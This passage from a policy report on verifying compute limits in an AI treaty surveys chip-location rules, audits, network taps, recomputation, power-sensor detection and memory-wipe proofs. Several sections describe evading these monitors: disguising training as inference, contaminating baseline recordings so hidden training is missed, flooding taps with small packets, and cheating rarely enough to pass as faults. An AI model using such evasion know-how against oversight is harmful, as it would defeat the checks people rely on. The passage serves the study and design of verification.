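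Technical standards could still change what counts as evidence. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. It covers quality management, so it will probably increase demand for consultants more than for cryptographers. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models, so it could still request one on evidence of training compute.

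### Chip rules could pay for location checks

Chip export rules in the United States are closer to what a treaty needs. Most of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and the proposed Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century.

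The evidence could vary in strength. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chip. "Attestation" here means a company's own statement, which is much weaker evidence than a signed report from hardware. Location signals rely on how long the chip takes to reply. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip over fibre means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away.

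Rehman (2026) finds several weak points in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman isn't a lawyer but quotes the text. The Commerce Department can choose any one of the bill's mechanisms. If it chooses inspections, they have to be "periodic" but don't have to be random, so a smuggler could put the chips back before a visit. The techniques also have to be feasible "on such date of enactment", which, read literally, would excuse companies from adopting better ones later.

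Companies that have to supply evidence also have a reason to call stronger forms of evidence impractical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including NVIDIA, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about his account.

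On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require some customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The customers are neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Congress hadn't yet passed the Chip Security Act, so a smuggling scandal and the prospect of a law were probably enough to create demand. At a hearing that week, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Senators also questioned his earlier statement that he had counted every chip shipped to one customer, so they clearly no longer accepted a company's word about where its chips were.

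China could reuse some of this technology, but the rule covers only chips that leave the United States, so China couldn't use it to find American chips in American data centres. China also wouldn't rely on an American company to write the tracking software, as the US government can.

Another rule, in force since 19 November, concerns remote access to chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, the Commerce Department now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To comply, an operator needs to know who its customers are and how much computing each one uses. Claims about computing use are relevant to a treaty, but the obvious evidence for them is contracts and bills, which won't expose a Chinese company that rents through a front company in another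 country.

### American safety bills would mainly buy audits

California's SB 53, which regulates the most advanced AI models, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks and that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, which gives a company that spends billions on AI little reason to buy better evidence than the law requires.

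Three federal bills would go further, though none had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Likely demand for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Audits |
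| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Audits, with far more at stake |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possibly limits on growth in capabilities or inputs | Direct access, and perhaps measurements of compute |

None of the three bills seems to require evidence that an outsider could check without trusting the evaluator. SAFE AI comes closest, because it would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". If the Center limited computing, one of the main inputs, a company would have to show that its total computing stayed under the limit, which is the same kind of claim as one under a treaty. But the company could show its records to the government evaluators on site. SAFE AI, the strictest of the three, might therefore create less demand for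 privacy-preserving proofs than the other two. Most of its measures would also take effect only after 18 months.

A compute threshold can also create demand for verifiable claims. Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) summarised the July version of FRONTIER, since revised, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later substantial modifications. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations, and another 4 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26. If the extra training counted as a substantial modification, the company would have a reason to leave it out of its records, and an auditor who sees only the company's own logs might not notice.

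Demand for audits is growing even without a new law. A White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews, according to the CBS News article *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Audits could increase demand for confidential computing. Harack points out that evaluators today can usually only ask a model questions, and that confidential computing would let developers give them deeper access without handing over the weights. A confidentiality agreement is cheaper, but while developers can sue a domestic auditor for breaking one, they usually can't sue an auditor that works for a foreign government.

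### Digital identity brought proofs into use

Laws on digital identity have helped bring zero-knowledge proofs to ordinary phones. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer its residents an identity wallet, an app that stores official documents, by about the end of 2026. The wallet must support techniques that prevent anyone from linking a person's transactions when a service doesn't need to know who they are. A non-binding explanatory passage in the regulation recommends zero-knowledge proofs by name.

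An age check shows why zero-knowledge proofs help. The government signs a digital identity card that contains the holder's date of birth. If the holder's phone shows the signed card to two websites, they can recognise the same person by comparing signatures. With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone can prove that it holds a validly signed card whose birth date makes the holder old enough, without revealing the date, the signature or the rest of the card.

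Google announced in 2025 that it was building such proofs into Google Wallet, with the dating app Bumble as a partner. When it released the code, it cited the EU regulation. European law probably wasn't its only reason, since Britain and many US states also require age checks on some websites. Google's prover uses sumcheck and hash-based commitments, as several AI provers do, so some of this engineering could help AI verification. But it only has to prove a statement about one signature and a few dates, which is tiny compared with what an AI prover has to handle.

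Even though the law favoured zero-knowledge proofs, the EU's own age-check app started with a simpler method that gave most of the privacy protection. The first version, released for testing in July 2025, used batches of single-use credentials, with zero-knowledge proofs planned for later. Each website sees a different signature, so websites can't link a user by comparing signatures. The issuer could still identify someone if it kept a list of the signatures and a website sent one back.

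### Some buyers don't need a law

A company that sells access to a model can save money by secretly substituting a smaller or compressed version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the original weights, and found measurable differences in 11 of them. Some of the differences may have innocent causes, such as changes in the serving software.

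The researchers found this without cryptography, by collecting outputs from each service and testing statistically whether the original weights would produce the same mix of answers. Any customer with enough computing power can run this test on an open model, but customers of a closed model have no original weights to compare with, so they would learn much more from a proof.

Price shouldn't put customers off. At Sable's 6.4 cents per request, a customer that sends a million requests a month could have one in every thousand proved for $64 a month. Persuading the provider to serve an integer version of the model, which Sable requires, would be harder. There seems to be no public data on how many customers ask for such proofs or would pay for them.

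A proof ties an answer to a published commitment, but a customer still has to know which model the commitment represents. An outside auditor could solve this by recording the commitment along with its findings, so that anyone can later check whether the findings still apply. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that proofs of model identity would let users check that the running model is the one that third parties evaluated. Without a way to check this, an audit from March reveals little about the model customers are using in June. A law that requires audits could therefore increase demand for proofs of identity, even if it never mentions cryptography.

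AI laboratories have their own reason to check which model is running, because an employee or an intruder might tamper with it. FlashProve could help, but a laboratory has its own weights, so it can recompute a sample of answers on a separate, well-guarded machine. This takes far less computation than proving them. Demand from laboratories may therefore support recomputation and secure record-keeping more than zero-knowledge proofs. Those methods would still be useful to an inspectorate.

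### What a compliance market would pay for

Harack expects one set of verification tools to serve many purposes. A company could use the same tools to show that it follows corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements, and so spend less on compliance. This argument is good because much of the cost of a verification system is the same whoever reads the results. A company that installs secure logging for its home regulator has already paid for most of what a foreign inspector would ask for. Regular use would also produce trained auditors, better software and a record of what goes wrong, all of which are missing today from tools for verifying treaties.

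A domestic regulator has much less to fear than country B because it can search offices, question employees under oath and prosecute people who lie, and it can usually trust a chip maker in its own country. Such a regulator would be sensible to accept NVIDIA's signature on a report, and wasteful to insist on hardware that resists its own government. A market built for that regulator would make the existing tools easier to use without making them much harder for a state to defeat.

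Auditors may compete to be lenient, too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a proposal under which AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator that found a serious problem would still get its fee, but the company could hire someone else next time. In a letter to the US Senate for a coalition that includes FAR.AI, ARI (2026) asks for mandatory, independent audits under standards set by the government.

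Requiring evidence too early is also risky. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework because its third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations depended on methods that don't yet exist. If a law requires an audit that nobody knows how to do, auditors will probably write a checklist, and companies will then defend it because they have paid to comply with it. Ziosi describes the same dilemma in AI policy generally, where acting early can entrench rules that don't work and waiting can leave people unprotected.

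A compliance market will probably help most with verifying claims about a model's identity and a chip's location, because domestic regulators also want to verify these. It will help less with protecting evidence from the data centre's owner or the chips' maker.

### Wording that would favour stronger evidence

Small changes in a law's wording can greatly affect what companies buy. The examples below are hypothetical, except for the two phrases from the Chip Security Act.

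| Wording | Cheapest way to comply | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The company must document its training compute | Write down a number | Keep signed records from which an evaluator can recalculate the total |
| Inspections must be "periodic" | Put everything in order before each visit | Inspectors choose the sites at random and give little notice |
| Techniques must be feasible "on such date of enactment" | Keep using the techniques of 2026 | The regulator reviews every two years what is feasible |
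| An evaluator must test the model | Serve a different version afterwards | The company must link a random sample of answers to the tested weights |
| The company must hire an evaluator | Hire a lenient one | The regulator assigns evaluators and pays them from a levy on companies |

It is usually better for a law to specify what the evidence must achieve than to name a technology. A law that named a proof system might have chosen one based on BN254, an elliptic curve whose estimated security has fallen since it was introduced. The most useful requirement would be that the evidence convince someone who trusts neither the company nor its suppliers. Lawmakers would have to define that precisely, because a cheaper method can easily meet most of a general requirement, as the EU's age-check app shows.

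A law can also reward strong evidence before requiring it is practical. A regulator could approve a model faster, or presume that a company complies, if the company provides proofs that outsiders can check. Companies that found this too expensive could keep submitting declarations until a fixed date. That would give suppliers of verification tools a few years of paying customers before every company had to provide proofs.

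The legal requirement that would most help a treaty is a complete account of the time a company's large AI clusters spent running, including work the company would rather not mention. None of the three federal bills seems to include this. Such a requirement would give companies a reason to buy the records that country B needs, though a domestic regulator might still accept records from equipment that the company itself controls.

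## How do inspection tools get built without a commercial market?

A rival state has no reason to trust records from equipment that the inspected company controls. Somebody has to pay for equipment that the rival state will trust, and there are few other customers to share the cost. Nuclear arms control had the same problem. No private company needs to know whether another country has tested a bomb or dismantled a warhead, so governments were the only buyers of tools to check these things.

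### Listening for nuclear tests

The most successful of these tools is the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The groundwork took decades. In 1959 the US government started Project Vela, which paid for satellites that could detect nuclear explosions and for research on telling underground tests from earthquakes. Vela also gave standard instruments to about 120 seismic stations in some 60 countries. Seismologists used the data to map earthquakes along the edges of tectonic plates, so in this case arms control money subsidised civilian science.

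The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, and very low-frequency sound and radioactive material in the air. About nine-tenths of the network is now working. Member states pay roughly $130 million a year for the organisation that runs it. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

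Governments kept paying for the monitoring stations even though the treaty isn't in force, as several states that have to ratify it, including the United States and China, never have. The stations were easier to build because manufacturers already sold seismometers for earthquake research and oil exploration, and radiation detectors for hospitals and laboratories. It also helped that the stations take measurements from far away, so a country can host one without revealing anything about its weapons.

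### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Confirming that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead is harder, because the radiation from a warhead reveals details of its design. An information barrier is a device that measures the radiation but shows only a yes or a no.

US laboratories built several inspection tools. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes two of them. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for inspectors to examine completely, and TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a scheme that would have used information barriers to inspect material from dismantled weapons. They developed the methods and a model legal agreement, but neither country put material under the scheme.

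Britain and Norway began a joint project on warhead inspection in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any, so the inspectors really couldn't see the measurements. Scientists from both countries designed an information barrier that used a germanium radiation detector. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state, with a cobalt source in place of a warhead. The project ran until 2015, when the two countries joined a wider partnership with the United States and Sweden. The project produced a working prototype, but there was no treaty to use it in. There seems to be no public figure for the project's total cost.

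The main technical obstacle was trust in the electronics. The inspector worries that a device built by the host has a hidden switch that makes it always answer yes, while the host worries that a device built by the inspector secretly stores the measurement. According to the same overview, after three decades researchers had failed to build electronics that both sides trusted, except for extremely simple chips.

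In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this. The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead and counts how many reach each detector on the far side. Suppose a genuine warhead lets about 2,000 neutrons through to one detector. The owner secretly preloads that detector with 3,000 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to about 5,000. The owner preloads every other detector to reach the same total, so the inspector sees about 5,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake that let 2,500 neutrons through to the first detector would bring its total to 5,500. A count of 5,000 typically varies by about 71 by chance, so the fake would stand out clearly.

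The owner could cheat by choosing preloads that suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns one set of detectors to the suspect item and the other to a warhead known to be genuine. A set preloaded for the fake ends up on the genuine warhead half the time and gives the wrong total. After ten rounds, a cheating owner's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024. The detectors contain drops of liquid that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics.

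A team at Princeton tested the idea on steel and aluminium cubes in 2016, and a team at MIT tested a related method on depleted uranium in 2018. The US nuclear security agency gave $25 million over five years to a consortium that included both universities. Nobody has used either method in a treaty inspection.

### Why some tools stayed prototypes

A much simpler radiation detector did reach routine use. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used neutron counters to tell the banned SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one. Inspectors under later US-Russian treaties used similar counters to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

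Politics, rather than a lack of money, probably explains most of why information barriers didn't get this far. The difficulty of trusting electronics explains much of the rest. The consortium's $25 million is only about what the test-ban organisation spends in ten weeks, but prototypes existed by the 1990s. The US-Russian treaties limited missiles, bombers and the warheads loaded on them, but none required inspectors to confirm that a particular object was a warhead. More money might have produced a better device, but nobody had anywhere to use it.

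AI inspection looks more like the information barrier than the seismic network, because the equipment has to sit inside country A's data centre and handle country A's secrets. But its one large advantage is that inspectors can rerun a computation.

### From a cable to a verdict

Network taps give B hashes of everything that enters or leaves the monitored machines, while A keeps the traffic itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how the two countries could get from those hashes to a verdict:

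1. Both countries receive the hashes and record when they arrived, and A lists which hashes belong to which job.
2. Later, B picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed evaluation room in A's data centre.
3. A feeds in the traffic behind those hashes, along with the model and the settings needed to repeat the job.
4. At least three separate machines check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the job. A trusts one of them, B trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
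5. If the machines agree, a pass or a fail leaves the room.

The hashes commit A to its evidence before A knows what B will ask for. If A can't produce traffic that matches the hashes, it fails the challenge.

The design doesn't need a chip that both countries trust. A may worry that B's tap leaks secrets along with the hashes, so a glass splitter gives A a copy of everything the tap sends, and A compares it with hashes recomputed from its own records. Inspectors can check the splitter with a microscope, much as they could count bubbles in the warhead test.

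B may worry that the fast AI chip in the evaluation room is rigged to confirm whatever A claimed. B therefore builds a small, simple device that holds A's claimed answer and sends the chip only the inputs, so the chip can't fake a match to an answer it hasn't received.

Taps at the edge of a data centre would be cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a unit of 256 GPUs generates about 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, mostly packaging, that is less than 1 gigabit per second. For a site of 200,000 GPUs with 100 times the expected traffic, he estimates that the hardware would cost $885,000, about 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost. Taps on links inside the building would cost more, roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's cost.

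*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the British hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports tests of the hashing step. A server with 32 processor cores kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not with the smallest packets. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card reached only about 162 gigabits per second. A tap that can't keep up leaves gaps in the record, and A could create gaps on purpose by flooding the link with tiny packets. Amodo plans to try reprogrammable chips next.

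The length of the hash matters too, because two different packets can share a hash by accident. At 595 million of the smallest packets per second, this would take about nine seconds on average with a 64-bit hash and more than a thousand years with a 128-bit hash.

The fastest hash functions in Amodo's tests also need a secret key. A needs the key to check that the tap isn't leaking, but someone who knows the key in advance may be able to construct two messages with the same hash. B could solve this by releasing each key only after receiving the hashes.

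### Rerunning a computation that doesn't repeat exactly

Rerunning the same prompt on a model often gives a slightly different result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs. An inspector therefore needs to distinguish differences caused by harmless rounding from those caused by a different model.

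Chatbots normally choose each token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise and taking the highest total. With DiFR, the provider and the inspector use the same random seed, so they add the same noise. Suppose the provider's totals are 5.40 for "dog" and 5.30 for "cat", while the inspector's are 5.38 and 5.32 because of rounding. Both still choose "dog". If the totals had been closer, they might have disagreed, but only by a tiny margin. If the provider instead claims "fish", whose total is 2.10 on the inspector's machine, its choice is 3.28 below the inspector's highest total. The inspector averages these margins over many tokens and compares the result with margins from honest machines.

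In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. DiFR almost perfectly distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original after 300 tokens. Apart from using an agreed seed, the provider doesn't have to change its serving software or do extra work. The inspector can process the finished text in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

The same approach can limit the smuggling of stolen weights, which A's staff or an intruder could hide in a model's answers by nudging its word choices. In tests on one 30-billion-parameter model, reported in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), it limited the hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. At that limit, stealing a large model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

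Repeating a computation exactly would be a better check than a statistical test, because any mismatch would be suspicious. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible for inference if the provider records details such as the batch size and software version. A critic of his design agreed, but not for training, which involves many more programs and carries the results of each step into the next. Requiring a whole training system to repeat exactly could slow down honest work as much as forbidden work.

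### Power sensors

Taps can't detect work whose results never leave the building, but that work still uses electricity. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work from power readings would be difficult when a state is trying to hide something. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Three papers that autumn filled much of that gap.

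In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise by the brief, deep dip in power when the program updated the weights.

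They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The hardest disguise to detect mixed ordinary inference with updates from low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that changes only a small add-on to the model. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

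Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach. He recorded the permitted work and flagged anything else, instead of teaching software to recognise training. He hid 188 short bursts of training inside inference, and the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One event is too few to estimate the rate well, but at that rate a site with 10,000 GPUs would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors couldn't investigate each one, though they could wait for several alarms before acting.

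The recordings of permitted work are also vulnerable to contamination. Kimpson set his alarm threshold using 340 samples of declared work. When he added 18 samples of training to them, the monitor missed all of the hidden training in one test. The monitor gave no sign of the problem, and testing it with undisguised training didn't reveal it either. Inspectors would have to be certain that nothing else was running while they made the recordings, which is hard in a building that A owns. The model in these tests had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts the disguise to evade the detector.

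A meter on the whole building is much easier to install than a probe on every GPU. In large training runs, thousands of GPUs compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate.

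The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same quality, so a run that normally costs $100 million might cost $193 million to $367 million.

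That study simulated all its power readings. The rhythm also shows only that a large synchronized job is running, so if A is allowed to train one model in the building, the meter can't show that A is training a different one.

### Proving that memory is empty

B could also limit hidden work by periodically making A erase all the data on its machines. A forbidden training run would then lose its progress unless A had already smuggled a copy past the taps.

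Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to prove the erasure. B sends a starting number, and A's machine fills its memory with values computed from that number, each one a hash of earlier values. B then asks for values at random positions and allows about a millisecond for each reply. If A kept a secret model in part of the memory, its machine would have to recompute the missing values when B asked for them. Amodo's test processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the time allowed, but recomputing a value would take at least 65,536, so the reply would be late.

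Amodo estimates from tests on smaller machines that wiping the working memory of one tray in an NVIDIA GB200 rack would take 43 minutes, or about 3 per cent of the machine's time if done daily. Wiping the disks as well would take more than 24 hours, so a practical system would probably need to keep them outside the wiped area. B also has to wipe connected machines at the same time, or A could move the data between them.

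### Why a covert cheat needs to be caught only once

None of these methods catches everything. But A loses something if B catches it cheating, unlike an attacker who doesn't mind discovery and can keep trying until an attack works. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who developed this idea, use the term "covert adversary" for a party that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. If A would gain G by cheating and lose L if caught, and the chance of getting caught is q, A can expect a net loss from cheating when qL is greater than G.

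Even a weak check can become reliable when repeated. If B has a 5 per cent chance of catching a violation on any given day, its chance over 90 days is 1 − 0.95^90, or 99 per cent. This assumes the days are independent, which may be too optimistic, because A can build a copy of the system and practise until it finds a trick that works every time. Using several different kinds of check helps, since a trick that defeats a power meter won't produce data to match a missing hash.

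The argument also assumes that A wants to stay hidden. If a state decides to leave the agreement and race ahead openly, the checks can only provide warning. One reader of Cankaya's design pointed out that deterrence may not work on a misaligned AI system either, because the system may not care about future punishment.

False alarms are the most serious objection. As with spot checks on proofs, A could cheat so rarely that the extra failures would be hard to distinguish from accidental ones, and B would probably dismiss them as technical faults. Catching A once is enough only if B can tell that the failure was deliberate.

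When a check consists of rerunning a computation, repeating it would help distinguish faults from cheating. A random hardware error should disappear when another machine reruns the same record, while an answer from a substituted model should fail again. Repetition would help much less with judgments such as whether somebody used a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, because inspection software could make the same mistake each time. Cankaya agrees that the two sides need a procedure for separating faults from cheating, but he hasn't specified one.

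### Prototypes so far

Most of the results above come from single components. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. The posts describing the two projects report no results from a complete system.

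At the AViD workshop in May, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a recomputation prototype that deals with reruns that don't exactly match the original, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. RAND's contributions were at an earlier stage. Anjay Friedman led a discussion on recording a model's inputs and outputs securely, and Mauricio Baker outlined a proposal based on memory challenges and proofs of erasure.

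These results are respectable for a young field, but they mainly cover inference, small models and single racks. Nobody seems to have shown that taps, recomputation, power sensors and memory wipes work together against a determined attacker.

### Which parts already have buyers

It isn't quite true that inspection methods have no market. Many of the parts do, although the buyers want them for other reasons.

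| Part | Existing buyers or users | What a treaty would add |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges, telephone companies, security teams | Protection from the building's owner |
| Recomputation | AI companies and customers of open models | Complete records and a room that neither side controls alone |
| Power meters | Data-centre and grid operators | Meters that A can't alter |
| One-way links | Classified networks | Parts that both sides can inspect |
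| Proof of erased memory | No obvious buyer | Wiping many connected machines at once |

Taps have the strongest market. The German stock exchange used 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, partly because European law requires such records. In the United States, roughly 100 service providers use one company's taps to comply with wiretap orders. Regulation created much of this demand, and governments can remove it. A US rule required federal agencies to keep 72 hours of full network traffic at the highest security tier until May 2026, when a more flexible rule replaced it.

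Suppliers are also trying to sell taps to AI companies. Garland Technology's *Is AI Infrastructure Developing a Dangerous Blind Spot?* (2026) promotes taps and one-way links as protection against outages and misuse of AI agents. This is advertising, so it is evidence only that one supplier hopes for a market.

Recomputation has a plausible commercial use because mistakes in serving AI models are common and expensive. Karvonen and colleagues report that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI checked other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model, some matched the reference only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of tool use. Anthropic had a bug that made its models worse for weeks before anyone found it. DiFR's code is free and works with a popular serving program, so customers of open models can start checking now. This helps adoption but brings in little money to develop the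 tool further.

A stock exchange that installs taps in its own building, or an AI company that reruns its own model on its own machines, doesn't have to worry that the building's owner will attack the equipment. Governments are probably the closest there is to a buyer for guarded installations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites with one-way links and mathematically verified components for national security work, and considers existing technology enough to build them. A government that bought such a site would pay for useful hardware, but its own guards would protect the site, and a rival state would want guards there too.

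Commercial trends could also make inspection harder. NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs in its largest racks with copper cables, which inspectors can't tap with a simple glass splitter. Google's TPU chips come in groups of more than 9,000, so a large training run could fit inside one group, and taps between groups would miss its traffic. Reading traffic inside these systems would require help from the manufacturers, who have no commercial reason to provide it. Confidential computing also encrypts more of the traffic. If only the protected hardware holds the keys, even an honest A may be unable to show B what a hash represents.

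Staff would probably cost more than the taps. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people. At $150,000 per person, ten posts would cost $7.5 million a year, more than eight times the one-off price of Cankaya's edge taps. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the price of a $9.3 billion data centre, so a government that wanted an agreement could easily afford it.

However, the low price of taps makes them unattractive to investors. A company that equipped 100 such sites would make a one-time sale of about $89 million in hardware, and only if governments signed an agreement. It would have to pay its engineers for years before knowing whether governments would sign.

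## When does a grant add to what the market already pays for?

A grant for network taps probably pays for work that nobody else would fund, but a grant to a prover company that has already raised $50 million might only let it spend some of that money on other things.

Additionality is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company planned to spend $4 million on a prover for neural networks. It receives a $1 million grant and spends $4.3 million in total, including the grant. The grant added $300,000 of research and freed $700,000 of the company's own money for something else.

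Economists say a grant crowds out private funding when it pays for work that the market would have funded anyway. A grant can also crowd out other work by bidding up the pay of scarce specialists, so that everyone else can afford fewer of them. But it can also draw private money in, for example by paying for a prototype that convinces investors.

No study seems to have measured any of these effects for AI verification. The evidence comes from much larger fields, mainly energy, medicine and defence.

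### Replacing private money

David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of research on whether public research money adds to private money or replaces it in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* In 11 of the 33 results they tabulated, public money mostly replaced private money. This happened in 9 of the 19 results about individual firms or parts of firms, but in only 2 of the 14 about whole industries or countries. They warn against simply counting results, because the programmes and methods differ so much. One study found that each public dollar displaced a private dollar, while another found that it attracted an additional one.

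In many of these studies, it is hard to separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the company that won it. Officials try to pick good companies, which would have invested more even without a grant. David and colleagues add that agencies want a high success rate, so they tend to favour projects with good commercial prospects, many of which companies would have paid for themselves. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, suggests rewarding officials for avoiding such projects but concedes that this would be hard.

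*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) separates the two by comparing small companies that narrowly won US Department of Energy grants with those that narrowly lost. Officials rank the companies in each competition without knowing how many will win. A typical competition has 11 applicants and one or two winners, so the lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser are often about equally good. Comparing them is therefore close to running a randomized experiment.

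Small, early grants were very effective. In Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, an award of up to $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. Companies that were short of cash benefited most. The benefit probably didn't come from the award's value as an endorsement. *The effects of R&D grants* (Santoleri et al.) supports this with evidence from another scheme, where companies that received a mark of quality but no money did no better afterwards.

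Larger grants had much weaker results. Winners of the first award could apply for a second of up to $1 million. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research, reports that the second award had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second award, and those companies were more likely to have raised venture capital. The larger grants therefore went disproportionately to companies that had not raised it.

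Companies that had won awards before also gained less from a new one. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, Howell (2019) estimates that each earlier award reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20 per cent. If those reductions compound, a company with five earlier awards gains about a third as much as a first-time winner.

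Like Howell's newcomers, start-ups working on inspection tools are young, short of cash and hard for investors to evaluate. But an energy company with a working prototype can look for ordinary customers, while a company with a treaty-grade tap has to wait for a treaty. A small grant would still add research, but it would be much less likely to bring in venture capital, so the next stage would need a grant too. Companies that prove which AI model answered a question have better commercial prospects, so they are more likely to attract investors after a grant, but also more likely to have managed without one.

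Another problem with broad subsidies is that people relabel what they were already doing. When US states gave tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, the number of angel investments rose by about 18 per cent. But NBER reports no apparent increase in new high-tech companies or jobs, partly because investors claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway. A tax credit for "AI verification" could easily have the same problem, since many computer security companies could describe their existing products as AI verification.

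### Bidding up specialists' pay

Most research spending goes to salaries. If a government doubles its research budget and the number of scientists stays the same, the main result will be higher pay for those scientists.

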